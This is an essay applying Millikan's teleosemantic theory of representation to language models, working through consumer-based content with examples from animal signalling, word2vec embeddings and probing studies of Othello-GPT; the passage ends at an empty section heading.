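# Consumers of representations in language models: Millikan's teleosemantics applied

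## How Millikan's theory gets content from consumers

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what a thought, signal or sentence is about by appeal to functions, in roughly the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan set out one of the first versions in her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. On her account, a representation is a state or sign that can be correct or incorrect. One system, the producer, makes it, and another, the consumer, responds to it. To find its content, one asks what had to be true in the past for the consumer's responses to succeed in the usual way.

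Millikan developed the theory for animals, human thought and human language. Its central question, what a representation is about, also arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model writes "Canberra". To produce that word, the model computes long lists of numbers, and altering some of them would change the word it writes. An internal state of this kind might be about a city and a country. It might be about text, and represent only that the word "Canberra" is likely to come next. Or it might describe nothing and simply direct the model to produce a word. On Millikan's theory, one cannot choose among these interpretations without knowing what uses the state, and a language model has several candidates for that role.

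### Proper functions and Normal conditions

A theory of representation has to allow for error, and simple theories have trouble doing so. Suppose that a state means whatever causes it. Joan glimpses a small fox and forms the belief that cats usually cause in her. Under this rule, the fox becomes part of the belief's meaning because it caused the belief, so Joan correctly believes that a cat or a small fox is present, and nobody could be wrong about anything. Peter Schulte and Karen Neander use this example in the 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). Functions can allow for error because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as when a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin.

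Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, describes the "proper function" of a type of thing as "what it has been doing to account for its continued reproduction". A thing may perform its proper function only rarely. For example, an eye blinks whenever something comes too close, and most blinks keep nothing out. But the reflex has spread because a small proportion of blinks did keep foreign matter out of the eye, so keeping it out is the reflex's proper function.

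Normal conditions, with a capital N, are the conditions that explain how earlier items performed their function when they succeeded. They need not be statistically usual. Marc Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* gives the example of sperm. The presence of an ovum is a Normal condition for a sperm cell to do its job, although very few sperm cells ever meet one.

A full account of how hearts have pumped blood would include even the constancy of gravity. To limit the detail, Millikan's 1984 book relies on what she calls the most proximate Normal explanation, whose definition Justine Kingsbury quotes in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*. One starts with some features of the thing's structure and adds the conditions that held, as uniformly as possible, when earlier things of its kind performed the function. One then adds natural laws and deduces the performance, using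 no more detail than the deduction needs. For the heart, the explanation mentions electrical impulses and a circuit of blood vessels, but not where the impulses come from.

Another of Millikan's refinements lets new states have functions, which matters a good deal for anything that learns. A chameleon may sit on a surface that no chameleon has ever sat on, and take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever worn. The pattern has no ancestors, so it can't have a function through its own history. But natural selection favoured the mechanism that arranges the pigment, and the function of that mechanism is to match the skin to the background and so hide the animal. The new pattern inherits the function of hiding the animal, which Millikan calls a derived proper function. In the same way, Kingsbury explains, the first person ever to believe that there is play-dough on a computer mouse has a belief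 with a function, because belief-forming mechanisms have one. A device can also have a derived function that it cannot perform, since, as Millikan points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, the mechanisms that produce such devices sometimes work under conditions that are not normal for them.

### From the beaver's splash to the frog's food

A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers nearby dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer, the others are the consumers, and the splash is the representation. Diving in response to splashes spread among beavers because it sometimes saved their ancestors from predators. It saved them when danger was present and wasted energy when it wasn't. The match between splash and danger therefore explains the success of diving, so the content of a splash is that there is danger.

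More exactly, the content of the beaver's splash is that there is danger here and now. Schulte and Neander treat the signal as the splash together with its time and place. A splash at one pond at noon and a splash at another at dusk then belong to one family of signals, and one rule covers the family: a splash at location *l* and time *t* corresponds to danger at location *l* and time *t*. Millikan calls such a correspondence a mapping rule. A beaver that splashes at a floating log has produced a false signal.

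The frog is a harder case, and the most discussed one in this literature. When a small, dark object moves across a frog's field of view, its visual system produces a signal and its tongue shoots out. Philosophers have disagreed about whether the signal represents a fly, a small dark moving thing, or food. Millikan answers the question by looking at the signal's consumer, which here is the motor mechanisms that launch the tongue.

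The content of a frog's signal depends on the function of its consumer. Frogs have kept the mechanisms that use these signals because the mechanisms fed their ancestors, so their proper function is to feed the frog. The theory then considers only the past occasions on which tongue-darting did feed a frog, leaving out the many on which it caught nothing or caught rubbish, and looks for the correspondence between signals and the world that helps to explain those successes. On each of those occasions, the signal occurred where and when there was something for a frog to eat. A correspondence with small, dark, moving things wouldn't explain the successes, because a drifting seed fits that description and doesn't feed the frog. The content of a signal at location *l* and time *t* is therefore that there is frog food at *l* at *t*. If someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the signal is false,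 even though the frog's eyes have worked properly.

Besides handling error, Millikan's theory explains why the signal in the frog's brain isn't about light. The signal depends on light reaching the retina, so a theory based only on causes has to explain why light isn't what it represents. On Millikan's theory, the reason is that light doesn't feed frogs. In *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, a comment on a psychological theory of perception and action, Millikan (2002) claims more generally that even the most primitive representations are mostly of distal affairs, that is, of things at some distance from the animal's sense organs. A language model takes in only text, and whether its states can also represent things beyond the text depends on what the consumers of those states need.

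Millikan's theory works the same way whether the consumer is in another animal, as when beavers signal to each other, or in the same one, as when a frog's tongue mechanisms respond to its visual system. David Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, shows this with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes and respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down. If each monkey's visual system also produces three kinds of brain state, which its motor system uses to guide the same three responses, then the explanation of the calls applies unchanged to the brain states.

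A consumer's job can be to make further representations rather than to act on the outside world. In Papineau's example, an early stage of vision detects the edges of things, and a later stage, the consumer, uses its outputs to build representations of whole objects. The early stage's outputs represent edges because the later stage uses them in ways that suit edges. If this is right, one part of a computation can consume another part's representations, as the inner layers of a language model would have to.

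A consumer of a representation must use it as a representation, not merely benefit from it. Kingsbury considers the desire for something sweet, which leads people to eat sugar and so helps the digestive system do its work. The digestive system doesn't use the desire as a representation, so it isn't a consumer of it. The consumers are the mechanisms that combine the desire with a belief that there is chocolate in the drawer, and then move the hand there.

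### The bee dance and its mapping rule

With beavers, only the time and place of the signal vary. The honeybee's dance shows a mapping rule with more variables in it. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight that includes a straight, waggling run. Other bees then fly out, and the direction and distance of their flight depend on the angle and length of the run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* give the rule in this form:

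dance at *x*° clockwise from the vertical, with a run of *y* cm → nectar at *x*° clockwise from the direction of the sun, at distance *k* × *y*

Here *k* is a constant that biologists have to find by experiment. If *k* were 50 metres per centimetre, a run of 2 cm at 30° would represent nectar 100 metres away, 30° clockwise from the sun. The theory uses this rule because it helps explain the bees' success. Bees that flew to the location given by the rule found nectar because the dances matched the nectar's position.

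The match between the dance and the flowers' location is a Normal condition for successful foraging, but not a necessary one. A bee that follows a mistaken dance might forage successfully if it comes across a different patch of flowers on the way. The dance is still false, because this kind of luck does not explain why bees have kept the habit of following dances.

Nicholas Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, examines how the rule extends to new cases. Perhaps no bee in history has happened to dance at exactly 84 degrees to the vertical. Such a dance would have a content all the same, because the rule relates changes in the dance to changes in the world. Let *M* be the mapping from dances to nectar locations, *f* the operation of rotating a dance by ten degrees, and *g* the operation of rotating a location by ten degrees around the hive. Then for any dance *d*,

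*M*(*f*(*d*)) = *g*(*M*(*d*)).

When the bee's dance is rotated, the place that the mapping rule assigns to it rotates around the hive by the same angle. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves structure in this way an isomorphism, and Millikan holds that genuine representations always belong to systems with such a mapping. Sentences work similarly, except that the change is replacing one name with another instead of rotating a dance.

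Shea doubts that the isomorphism itself helps fix content. Any two sets of the same size can be mapped one-to-one in many ways, most of them arbitrary, and for any operation on the first set one can construct a matching operation on the second. We therefore learn very little from the fact that a set of dances is isomorphic to a set of places. On Shea's reading, the functions of the producer and consumer determine which mapping matters, and an isomorphism then follows automatically. This seems correct, and it limits what researchers can conclude about neural networks. On Millikan's theory, even a striking correspondence between a network's internal states and positions on a map bears on content only if some consumer's success has depended on it.

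### Description and direction

The examples so far have all looked like reports, but representations can also direct behavior. Millikan borrows an illustration from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which the same list of groceries might serve as a shopping list or as an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the list is wrong if it is an inventory, but the shopper has made the mistake if it is a shopping list.

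For Millikan, a representation is directive when its proper function is to guide its consumer into bringing something about. Desires and imperative sentences are directive, and the content of each is the state of affairs it has the function of producing. The content of a descriptive representation is a condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed as designed when the representation guides it. Millikan's example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief helps its owner stay dry by leading them to the closet, which works in the ordinary way only if an umbrella is there.

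Many simple signals both describe and direct. When a hen finds food and calls, its chicks come running. The call's function is to bring them over to eat, so it has a directive content, roughly "come here now and eat". It can perform that function only if food is there, so it also has a descriptive content, roughly "here's food now". Millikan named such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She does not regard them as a description and an order joined together. An animal can use a purely descriptive state only by combining it with a goal, and a purely directive one only by combining it with facts, so using either requires practical inference. The chick doesn't need that ability, because the call leads directly to running. The bee dance is also a pushmi-pullyu representation, since it represents both where the nectar is and where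 to fly.

Human language also has pushmi-pullyu forms. "We don't eat peas with our fingers", said to a child, both describes what people do and instructs the child to do the same. Ordinary declarative sentences are closer to pure description. Millikan explains in *The Language–Thought Partnership* (2014) that their stabilizing function, the effect that keeps speakers using the form and hearers responding to it, is to produce true beliefs in hearers.

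Artiga argues that the category of representations that are both descriptive and directive is too broad. On the standard definitions, every consumer has the function of producing some effect. If a representation has directive content whenever its function is to make a consumer produce some effect, then every representation is directive as well as descriptive, even a belief, and the contrast between primitive and sophisticated representations disappears. Millikan's discussion of the hen contains part of a reply, since she assumes that the call makes the chick act without an intervening belief and inference. But that assumption is about the mechanism in the chick and isn't part of the definition. The problem also arises for language models. Nearly every internal state in a model has some effect on the next word, so one could too easily conclude that all such states are instructions to write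 something.

### Does the consumer alone fix content?

In Papineau's version of teleosemantics, a representation's content depends on how its consumers respond to it, and what prompts the producer is irrelevant. If vervets respond to a call in the way that suits an eagle, the call means "eagle", even if the callers regularly produce it when they see clouds and low-flying aeroplanes. Many readers have attributed the same view to Millikan, and her earlier writings lend support to that reading. Shea, in an essay on Millikan's account of concepts, calls the need for a consumer to fix content a distinctive feature of her 1984 theory.

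Millikan rejects this reading. Schulte and Neander report this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a personal communication and an unpublished manuscript, and they find support for it in her later publications. In her 2017 book, *Beyond Concepts*, she argues that a representation produced in the Normal way always carries natural information about its content, the kind of information that tracks in the snow carry about the animal that made them.

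An old objection shows why the producer matters. A frog may sicken if it eats an infected fly, or die if it shoots out its tongue beside a crow. If content includes everything that past success required, the frog's signal must mean that there is uninfected food, that no crow is nearby, and so on indefinitely. Millikan replies that the signal could have this content only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing signals that match such a condition. To have that function, the system would have to be sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and nothing that reaches the frog's eye does. The reply is plausible about frogs, but it makes content depend partly on the producer. Schulte and Neander leave open whether Millikan had to change her original view to give this reply.

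Shea argues that content that depends only on the conditions for a consumer's success cannot also explain that success. He proposes adding the condition that a simple representation must carry correlational information about what it represents. In a reply published alongside his paper, Millikan maintains that one can explain successful behaviour by the truth of the representations behind it without mentioning natural information. She uses information to explain what feeds the system, and she prefers a more local kind than Shea's. Both still expect a working producer to be connected to what its representations are about. For a language model, one therefore has to find the consumer and also ask whether anything on the input side could have made the state match what the consumer needs.

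### Candidate consumers in a language model

A language model is a neural network, a calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each position in the text, using the previous layer's vectors for that position and earlier ones. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

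Engineers set the weights by training. In the first and longest phase, the network goes through a vast quantity of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually followed. If the text continues with "Canberra", the penalty is about 0.11 if the network gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.

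In post-training, engineers then train the network further on example dialogues, people's preferences between answers, or rewards. The rewards often come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. Post-training produces an output policy, a learned way of choosing the next token given the text so far.

Several things might count as consumers of the state behind "Canberra". The prediction step turns a vector into probabilities. Later layers take in the activations that earlier layers computed, and the readout is the part of the calculation that turns those activations into an answer. The output policy as a whole uses whatever the network has encoded to choose words. Outside the network, a person reads the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and may act on it, and during post-training a reward model scores the same sentence. Many recent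 models also write out their reasoning before they answer, then take in that text as a reader would.

### Four tests for a consumer

Millikan nowhere offers a checklist, but her texts and those of her expositors support four tests that one can apply to each candidate.

1. History: selection or learning shaped the candidate to do what it does.
2. Variation: the candidate responds differently to different states.
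3. Success: the candidate has done its job because the states matched something.
4. Cooperation: selection or learning shaped producer and candidate to work together.

The history test comes from the notion of proper function. A system that arose by accident has no function, so it can neither succeed nor fail. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of history can give a system a function. Neander's 1991 definition of biological function mentions genotypes and inclusive fitness, which no computer program has, but it was a definition for physiology. Millikan's account is broader and allows functions that come from individual learning and from the copying of cultural items. Justin Garson goes further and counts as selection any process that retains some variants and drops others, even if nothing is copied. Training a network resembles Garson's kind of selection more than natural selection,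 since it adjusts one set of weights and doesn't breed from a population. Some philosophers reject historical accounts and define a part's function by its present contribution to what the whole system does. Critics object that this approach cannot explain malfunction.

Theorists who agree that a thing's function depends on its history can still disagree about which part of that history counts. An emu's vestigial wings no longer have the function of flight, although selection once favoured flight in its ancestors' forelimbs, so some theorists count only recent selection. Post-training is the recent part of a language model's history, and it could either preserve or replace a function acquired in the first phase of training.

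The clearest source for the variation test is a remark in Millikan's 2004 book, *Varieties of Meaning*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its notes. She requires that the sign differ when the world differs, and that consumers respond to the different signs in different and useful ways. A watching bee meets this requirement because it flies in different directions for different dances. The test also explains why a frog's signal doesn't represent oxygen, even though frogs need oxygen to benefit from flies, because the oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs. Her interpreters developed this explanation from the remark, but Millikan herself seems to favour a different one.

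The success test is the core of the theory, and Millikan states it almost in these terms in the 1995 paper, when she explains what makes a representation descriptive. (For a directive representation, the match comes afterwards, when the consumer has produced what the representation directs.) The test is also the most criticized part of the theory. Theorists such as Neander hold that content depends on what the producer has the function of responding to, so the consumer is not essential. Others object that the test assigns the wrong contents, as in Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary creatures that benefit from a state for reasons unconnected with what seems to cause it. And some beliefs appear to serve their function whether or not they are true. Kingsbury discusses the belief that childbirth is not extremely painful, which might make a woman more willing to have another child however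 painful it really is. She answers that content comes from the mapping rule for the whole system of beliefs, and that this system has survived because its members were true often enough. Only a mechanism that produced falsehoods because they were false, without relying on other mechanisms whose function is to produce true beliefs, would be a real counterexample. This reply is strong where beliefs form a system, but it would be weaker for a network that training had rewarded mainly for pleasing its users.

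The cooperation test rules out eavesdroppers. Evolution may have shaped a predator to home in on a mating call, but the call did not evolve to serve the predator. In Millikan's account of signals and sentences, the spread of representations and the spread of proper reactions to them are "each dependent on and tailored to the other". Ulrich Stegmann (2009), in *A Consumer‐Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, objects that many animal signals show no such cooperation, although biologists routinely credit them with content. Kim Sterelny raised similar doubts in 1995. Schulte and Neander set the objection aside because it concerns signals between animals, whereas their subject is states within a single mind. But even within a single mind, some philosophers question whether anything as intricate as a vertebrate brain divides into producers and consumers at all. The same question applies to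 a network in which every layer both takes in activations and makes new ones.

Both disputes matter for language models, because some candidate consumers are inside the network and others are outside it. Training adjusts a network's earlier and later layers together to reduce a single loss, so they are about as strong a case of cooperation as there could be, provided that one can tell producer from consumer. A person who reads the model's answer is separate from the network and formed their reading habits long before the model existed.

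## Word embeddings read by a prediction step

Word2vec, a program that researchers at Google released in 2013, reads a large body of text and assigns each word a vector, called a word embedding. Word2vec is much simpler than a chatbot. It doesn't generate text, and it gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Its vectors still seem to capture something about meaning. In the best-known example, from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "queen".

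In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, an article in *Mind & Language*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory uses a consumer-based version of teleosemantics to work out what word embeddings represent. In a talk with the same title, Mallory (2023) chose word2vec as the starting point for applying the theory to language models. Word2vec has no fine-tuning and no attention heads, which later models use to combine information from different positions in a text.

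### How word2vec trains its vectors

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes skip-gram with negative sampling, the clearest variant of word2vec for this purpose. The program pairs each word in the text with its contexts, the words a few places to either side. Every word has two vectors, a word vector for when it is at the centre and a context vector for when it is a neighbour.

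A scoring step then estimates whether a given pair of words came from the text or from a random draw. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, give its formula. For a word *w* with word vector *v*<sub>w</sub>, and a context *c* with context vector *u*<sub>c</sub>,

*p*(the pair is real) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*u*<sub>c</sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub></sup>).

The dot product *u*<sub>c</sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub> is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a dot product of 2 gives about 0.88.

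Training has to include random pairs as well as real ones. As Goldberg and Levy point out, a program that saw only real pairs could give every word the same vector, make all the dot products about 40, and be practically certain every time. So for each real pair, word2vec draws *k* other context words at random and treats those pairs as false. Writing σ(*x*) for 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) and *n*<sub>1</sub> to *n*<sub>k</sub> for the random words, training adjusts the vectors to increase

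log σ(*u*<sub>c</sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub>) + log σ(−*u*<sub>n<sub>1</sub></sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub>) + … + log σ(−*u*<sub>n<sub>k</sub></sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub>).

*word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (Rong 2014) derives the adjustments. The error on a pair is its probability minus 1 if the pair is real, and just its probability if the pair is random. To adjust a context vector, the program multiplies the word vector by the error and subtracts a small fraction of the result. To adjust the word vector, it multiplies each context vector by the error on that pair, adds up the results, and subtracts a small fraction of the sum.

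Suppose that the vectors have only two numbers each. The word vector for "king" is (1, 2), the context vector for "throne" is (2, 0) and the context vector for "carburettor" is (0, 1). The text has "throne" near "king", and the program draws "carburettor" at random. Both dot products are 2, so both pairs get a probability of 0.88. The error is −0.12 for "throne" and 0.88 for "carburettor". If the fraction is 0.1, one update makes these changes:

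| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "king" (word) | (1, 2) | (1.02, 1.91) |
| "throne" (context) | (2, 0) | (2.01, 0.02) |
| "carburettor" (context) | (0, 1) | (−0.09, 0.82) |

The real pair now gets 0.89 and the random pair 0.82. The program repeats this for every pair in the text.

### What the scoring step needs

On a natural reconstruction of Mallory's analysis, the producer is the part of the program that supplies a word's vector, and the consumer is the scoring step, including its context vectors. The content of the word vectors is then whatever they had to match for the scoring step to do its job.

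One can calculate the answer. Let *P*(*c*|*w*) be the share of *w*'s neighbours in the text that are *c*, and let *N*(*c*) be the chance of drawing *c* at random. For every real pair the program also sees *k* random ones, so the best possible estimate that a pair is real is *P*(*c*|*w*) / (*P*(*c*|*w*) + *k* *N*(*c*)). Setting this equal to the scoring formula and solving for the dot product gives

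*u*<sub>c</sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub> = log (*P*(*c*|*w*) / *N*(*c*)) − log *k*.

This is a mapping rule. If *k* is 1, a dot product of 2 means that the context word appears near *w* about 7.4 times as often as it would by chance. If *k* is 5, the same dot product means about 37 times as often. Interpreting the dot product therefore requires knowing *k*, much as interpreting a bee's dance requires knowing how many metres a centimetre of waggling stands for. In practice, vectors of a few hundred numbers fit the rule only approximately. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), Goldberg and Levy connected word2vec to a table of such log ratios in another 2014 paper.

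The scoring step passes the four tests for a consumer. It has a history, because its context vectors began as arbitrary numbers and training shaped them. It responds differently to different word vectors. Its successes depended on a match, because it distinguished real pairs from random ones to the extent that the dot products followed the frequencies in the text. It also cooperates with its producer in an unusually literal way, because the update to each vector contains the other one. Rong compares this to strings by which words that occur together pull each other's vectors back and forth.

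The word vectors and context vectors work together so closely that it is hard to say which side is the producer. Their dot product is the same in either order, so one could equally treat the context vectors as the representations and the word vectors as part of their consumer. This is a weakness in the division between producer and consumer, but it makes little difference to the content, because either way the two sets of vectors succeed together by matching how often words occur near each other.

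The facts the vectors must match are therefore about text. Mallory likewise concludes that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. Mikolov and colleagues had already suggested in 2013, without any philosophical theory, that a word's vector stands for the contexts the word occurs in and how common each is.

If "tablet" comes to mean a computer after training has ended, it seems better to say that its old vector still correctly describes the training text than to call the vector false. The scoring step got its present form from pairs in that particular collection of text. Mallory's wording would also fit a broader reading, on which the vector is about how people use the word in general.

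### Description, direction and features

Mallory also argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. The directive content would be roughly "give these context words high scores and those low ones". This fits Millikan's account of the hen's call, because the program simply multiplies the vector without first combining it with a separate goal.

A vector's descriptive content can be wrong even when the scoring step follows its directive content exactly. This happened before the update in the example, when the vector for "king" led the step to give "carburettor" a probability of 0.88. The directive content adds little here, though, because the scoring step treats every vector in the same way, and Artiga's complaint that any consumer's input would count as directive applies fully.

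Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. One can think of a feature as a direction that many vectors share, such as the direction from "man" to "woman". The dot product sums the contributions from different directions, so a feature raises the scores of some context words and lowers others regardless of the rest of the vector. The whole embedding for "queen" represents how often each context word appears near "queen". Its component along the direction from "man" to "woman" represents something narrower, for instance that "she" is more common near "queen" than near otherwise similar words.

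The individual numbers in a vector do not have such contents. Rotating all the word vectors and context vectors in the same way changes the numbers but leaves every dot product the same, so the scoring step behaves exactly as before. This bears on Mallory's question in the talk about how to decide which items in a neural network are the vehicles of representation, the things that carry content.

### King, queen, man and woman

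Millikan requires that changes in a representation correspond to changes in what it represents, as when a rotated bee dance stands for a rotated location. Mallory argues that embeddings meet this condition, and the mapping rule above shows how. When one subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", the terms for random draws cancel:

*u*<sub>c</sub> · (*v*<sub>woman</sub> − *v*<sub>man</sub>) = log (*P*(*c*|woman) / *P*(*c*|man)).

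Adding this difference to the vector for "king" therefore multiplies the frequency of each context word by the ratio of its frequency near "woman" to its frequency near "man". Suppose that "she" makes up 2 in every 1,000 neighbours of "man", 20 of "woman" and 1 of "king". The new vector then represents a word that has "she" as 10 in every 1,000 neighbours. If "throne" is equally rare near "man" and "woman", its frequency stays as high as it was for "king". A word that occurs often with both "throne" and "she" is likely to be "queen".

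This calculation works if the ratio between "queen" and "king" is about the same as the ratio between "woman" and "man" for every context word, and it makes no reference to monarchs. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why the ratios match. In its model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Analogies then hold exactly for embeddings built from the logarithms of the frequency ratios. The model also accounts for an earlier finding that the analogies still hold when researchers delete from the data every pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart. The arithmetic doesn't need sentences that mention both "king" and "queen", because it depends on how often each appears with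 thousands of other words.

The example is neater than most of the results. Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three input words from the search for the nearest vector. After training on a billion words of news, their best skip-gram models correctly completed 61% of a standard set of analogies.

On Millikan's account, the vectors for "king" and "queen" do not represent royalty by way of text in the way that a frog's signal represents food by way of light. The frog's tongue mechanisms have fed the frog only when food was there. The scoring step only has to distinguish real word pairs from random ones, and it would do so equally well on novels set in a country where every king is a woman. Royalty, a property of people, helps explain why they wrote "king" and "queen" near "throne", but Millikan's most proximate explanation leaves out causes that far back, just as it leaves out the source of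 the heart's electrical impulses.

The same reasoning applies to more striking correspondences. Language models tend to arrange the months of the year in a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this to a symmetry in the text: how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word embedding models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to other symmetries, including those behind the spherical arrangement of celestial objects, using word embeddings and four old astronomy books. These vectors match both the sky and the books, but if the books had misplaced a star, the scoring step would have needed vectors with the same error.

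None of this settles the matter for large language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that the states of these models can be about things outside language.

### The same vectors in a search engine

Engineers seldom want word2vec for its scoring step. Mikolov and colleagues wrote that their model was "only concerned with learning high-quality vector representations", which other programs could use. For example, a search engine can rank pages by how close the vectors of their words are to those of the words in a query, so a search for "monarch" can find a page that mentions queens but not monarchs.

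The vectors already carry information about which words belong to the same topic when engineers install them. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four conditions that people look for in a representation: that it carries information, that the information is useful, that its format is usable, and that the system actually uses it. The newly installed vectors could meet all four. On Millikan's theory they would still have no new content, because no process has yet preserved this use of them for its success.

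That changes if the engineers keep the search engine and continue copying the vectors into new versions of it because it finds what people want. Its success depends on a different match, in which searchers would accept words with similar vectors as substitutes for each other. The representation also changes, because the scoring step used one word's vector at a time, whereas the search engine uses the closeness of two vectors.

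The same vectors can therefore be false for one consumer and not for the other. "Raise" and "lower" occur in many of the same contexts, so their vectors may be close, and both may describe the training text perfectly. A nurse who searches for drugs that raise blood pressure could then get pages about drugs that lower it. The closeness of the vectors falsely signals to the search engine that one word can replace the other, although nothing is false for the scoring step. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in systems that look up documents for a language model, where the embedding matches the wording but not the content, so the system retrieves a passage that only resembles the answer.

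Whether the search engine fully qualifies as a consumer depends on the cooperation test. Word2vec's training did not use search results, which makes the engine look like a predator that homes in on its prey's mating call. Yet the vectors were meant for reuse, and their designers chose between training methods partly by their scores on analogies, a task that the scoring step never performed. Mallory's talk discusses the debate about whether designers' intentions can give an artefact its function. If they can, these vectors had the function of serving later programs from the start, but "serve later programs" is too vague to give a vector any particular truth condition. The search engine is a much clearer case of a consumer if engineers later adjust the vectors according to which results people click. Producer and consumer then shape each other, and the content that the search engine needs is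 as good a candidate for what the vectors represent as the content that the scoring step needed.

For the scoring step, the vector for "king" represents each context word as occurring near "king" in the training text as often as the mapping rule implies. It also directs the step to score pairs accordingly. If training had stopped before the update in the worked example, and "carburettor" never occurred near "king" in the text, the vector would be false even if actual kings often worked with carburettors.

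## A game board encoded in Othello-GPT and read by later layers

Othello-GPT is a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained only to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "C5 C6", without giving it the rules or any sign that a board existed. In *Emergent World Representations*, they found that its activations encode which discs lie on which squares, and that editing this encoding changes the moves the model predicts. Word2vec has only one step that could consume its vectors, but a state in the middle of Othello-GPT passes through several more layers before the model predicts a move, and any of those layers might be the state's consumer.

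In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move places a disc on an empty square and traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, but the list of moves doesn't record these changes.

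### What the experiments found

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers. Each activation is a vector of 512 numbers, and the vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another on championship games. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because a model trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

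To find out what the network encodes, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict each square's contents from an activation. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activation's numbers, misclassified more than 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with roughly 26% on an untrained network.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify squares as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% for the colours. Millikan's theory offers a reason to prefer the new labels. The rule for legal moves is the same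 for both players, so a later layer that uses "mine" and "yours" needs only one version of the rule.

A probe shows that researchers can decode the board, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the activations in several successive layers until the probe decoded a board with one disc's colour changed. They then took as many of the model's most probable moves as the altered board had legal moves, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues obtained similar results by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Editing a single layer was not enough; in one of Li and colleagues' examples, the next layer restored the disc's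 original colour.

Later studies extended these results to other models and variants of the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to 2.8–6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. *MetaOthello* (2026) found the same "mine", "yours" and "empty" encoding in models trained on a mixture of games with different rules.

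*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and their contents as separate factors in the encoding. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, give the formula for such a probe. For an activation *h*, the score for square *s* having contents *c* is

*r*<sub>s</sub><sup>⊤</sup> *M*(*h*) *f*<sub>c</sub>,

where *r*<sub>s</sub> is a vector for the square, *f*<sub>c</sub> is a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and *M*(*h*) is a matrix computed from the activation. This probe was right about 99.2% of squares, almost as many as a linear probe with nearly twice as many adjustable numbers. The formula resembles the mapping rule for the bee dance, in that one rule covers every square and every position.

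### One flipped disc, two consumers

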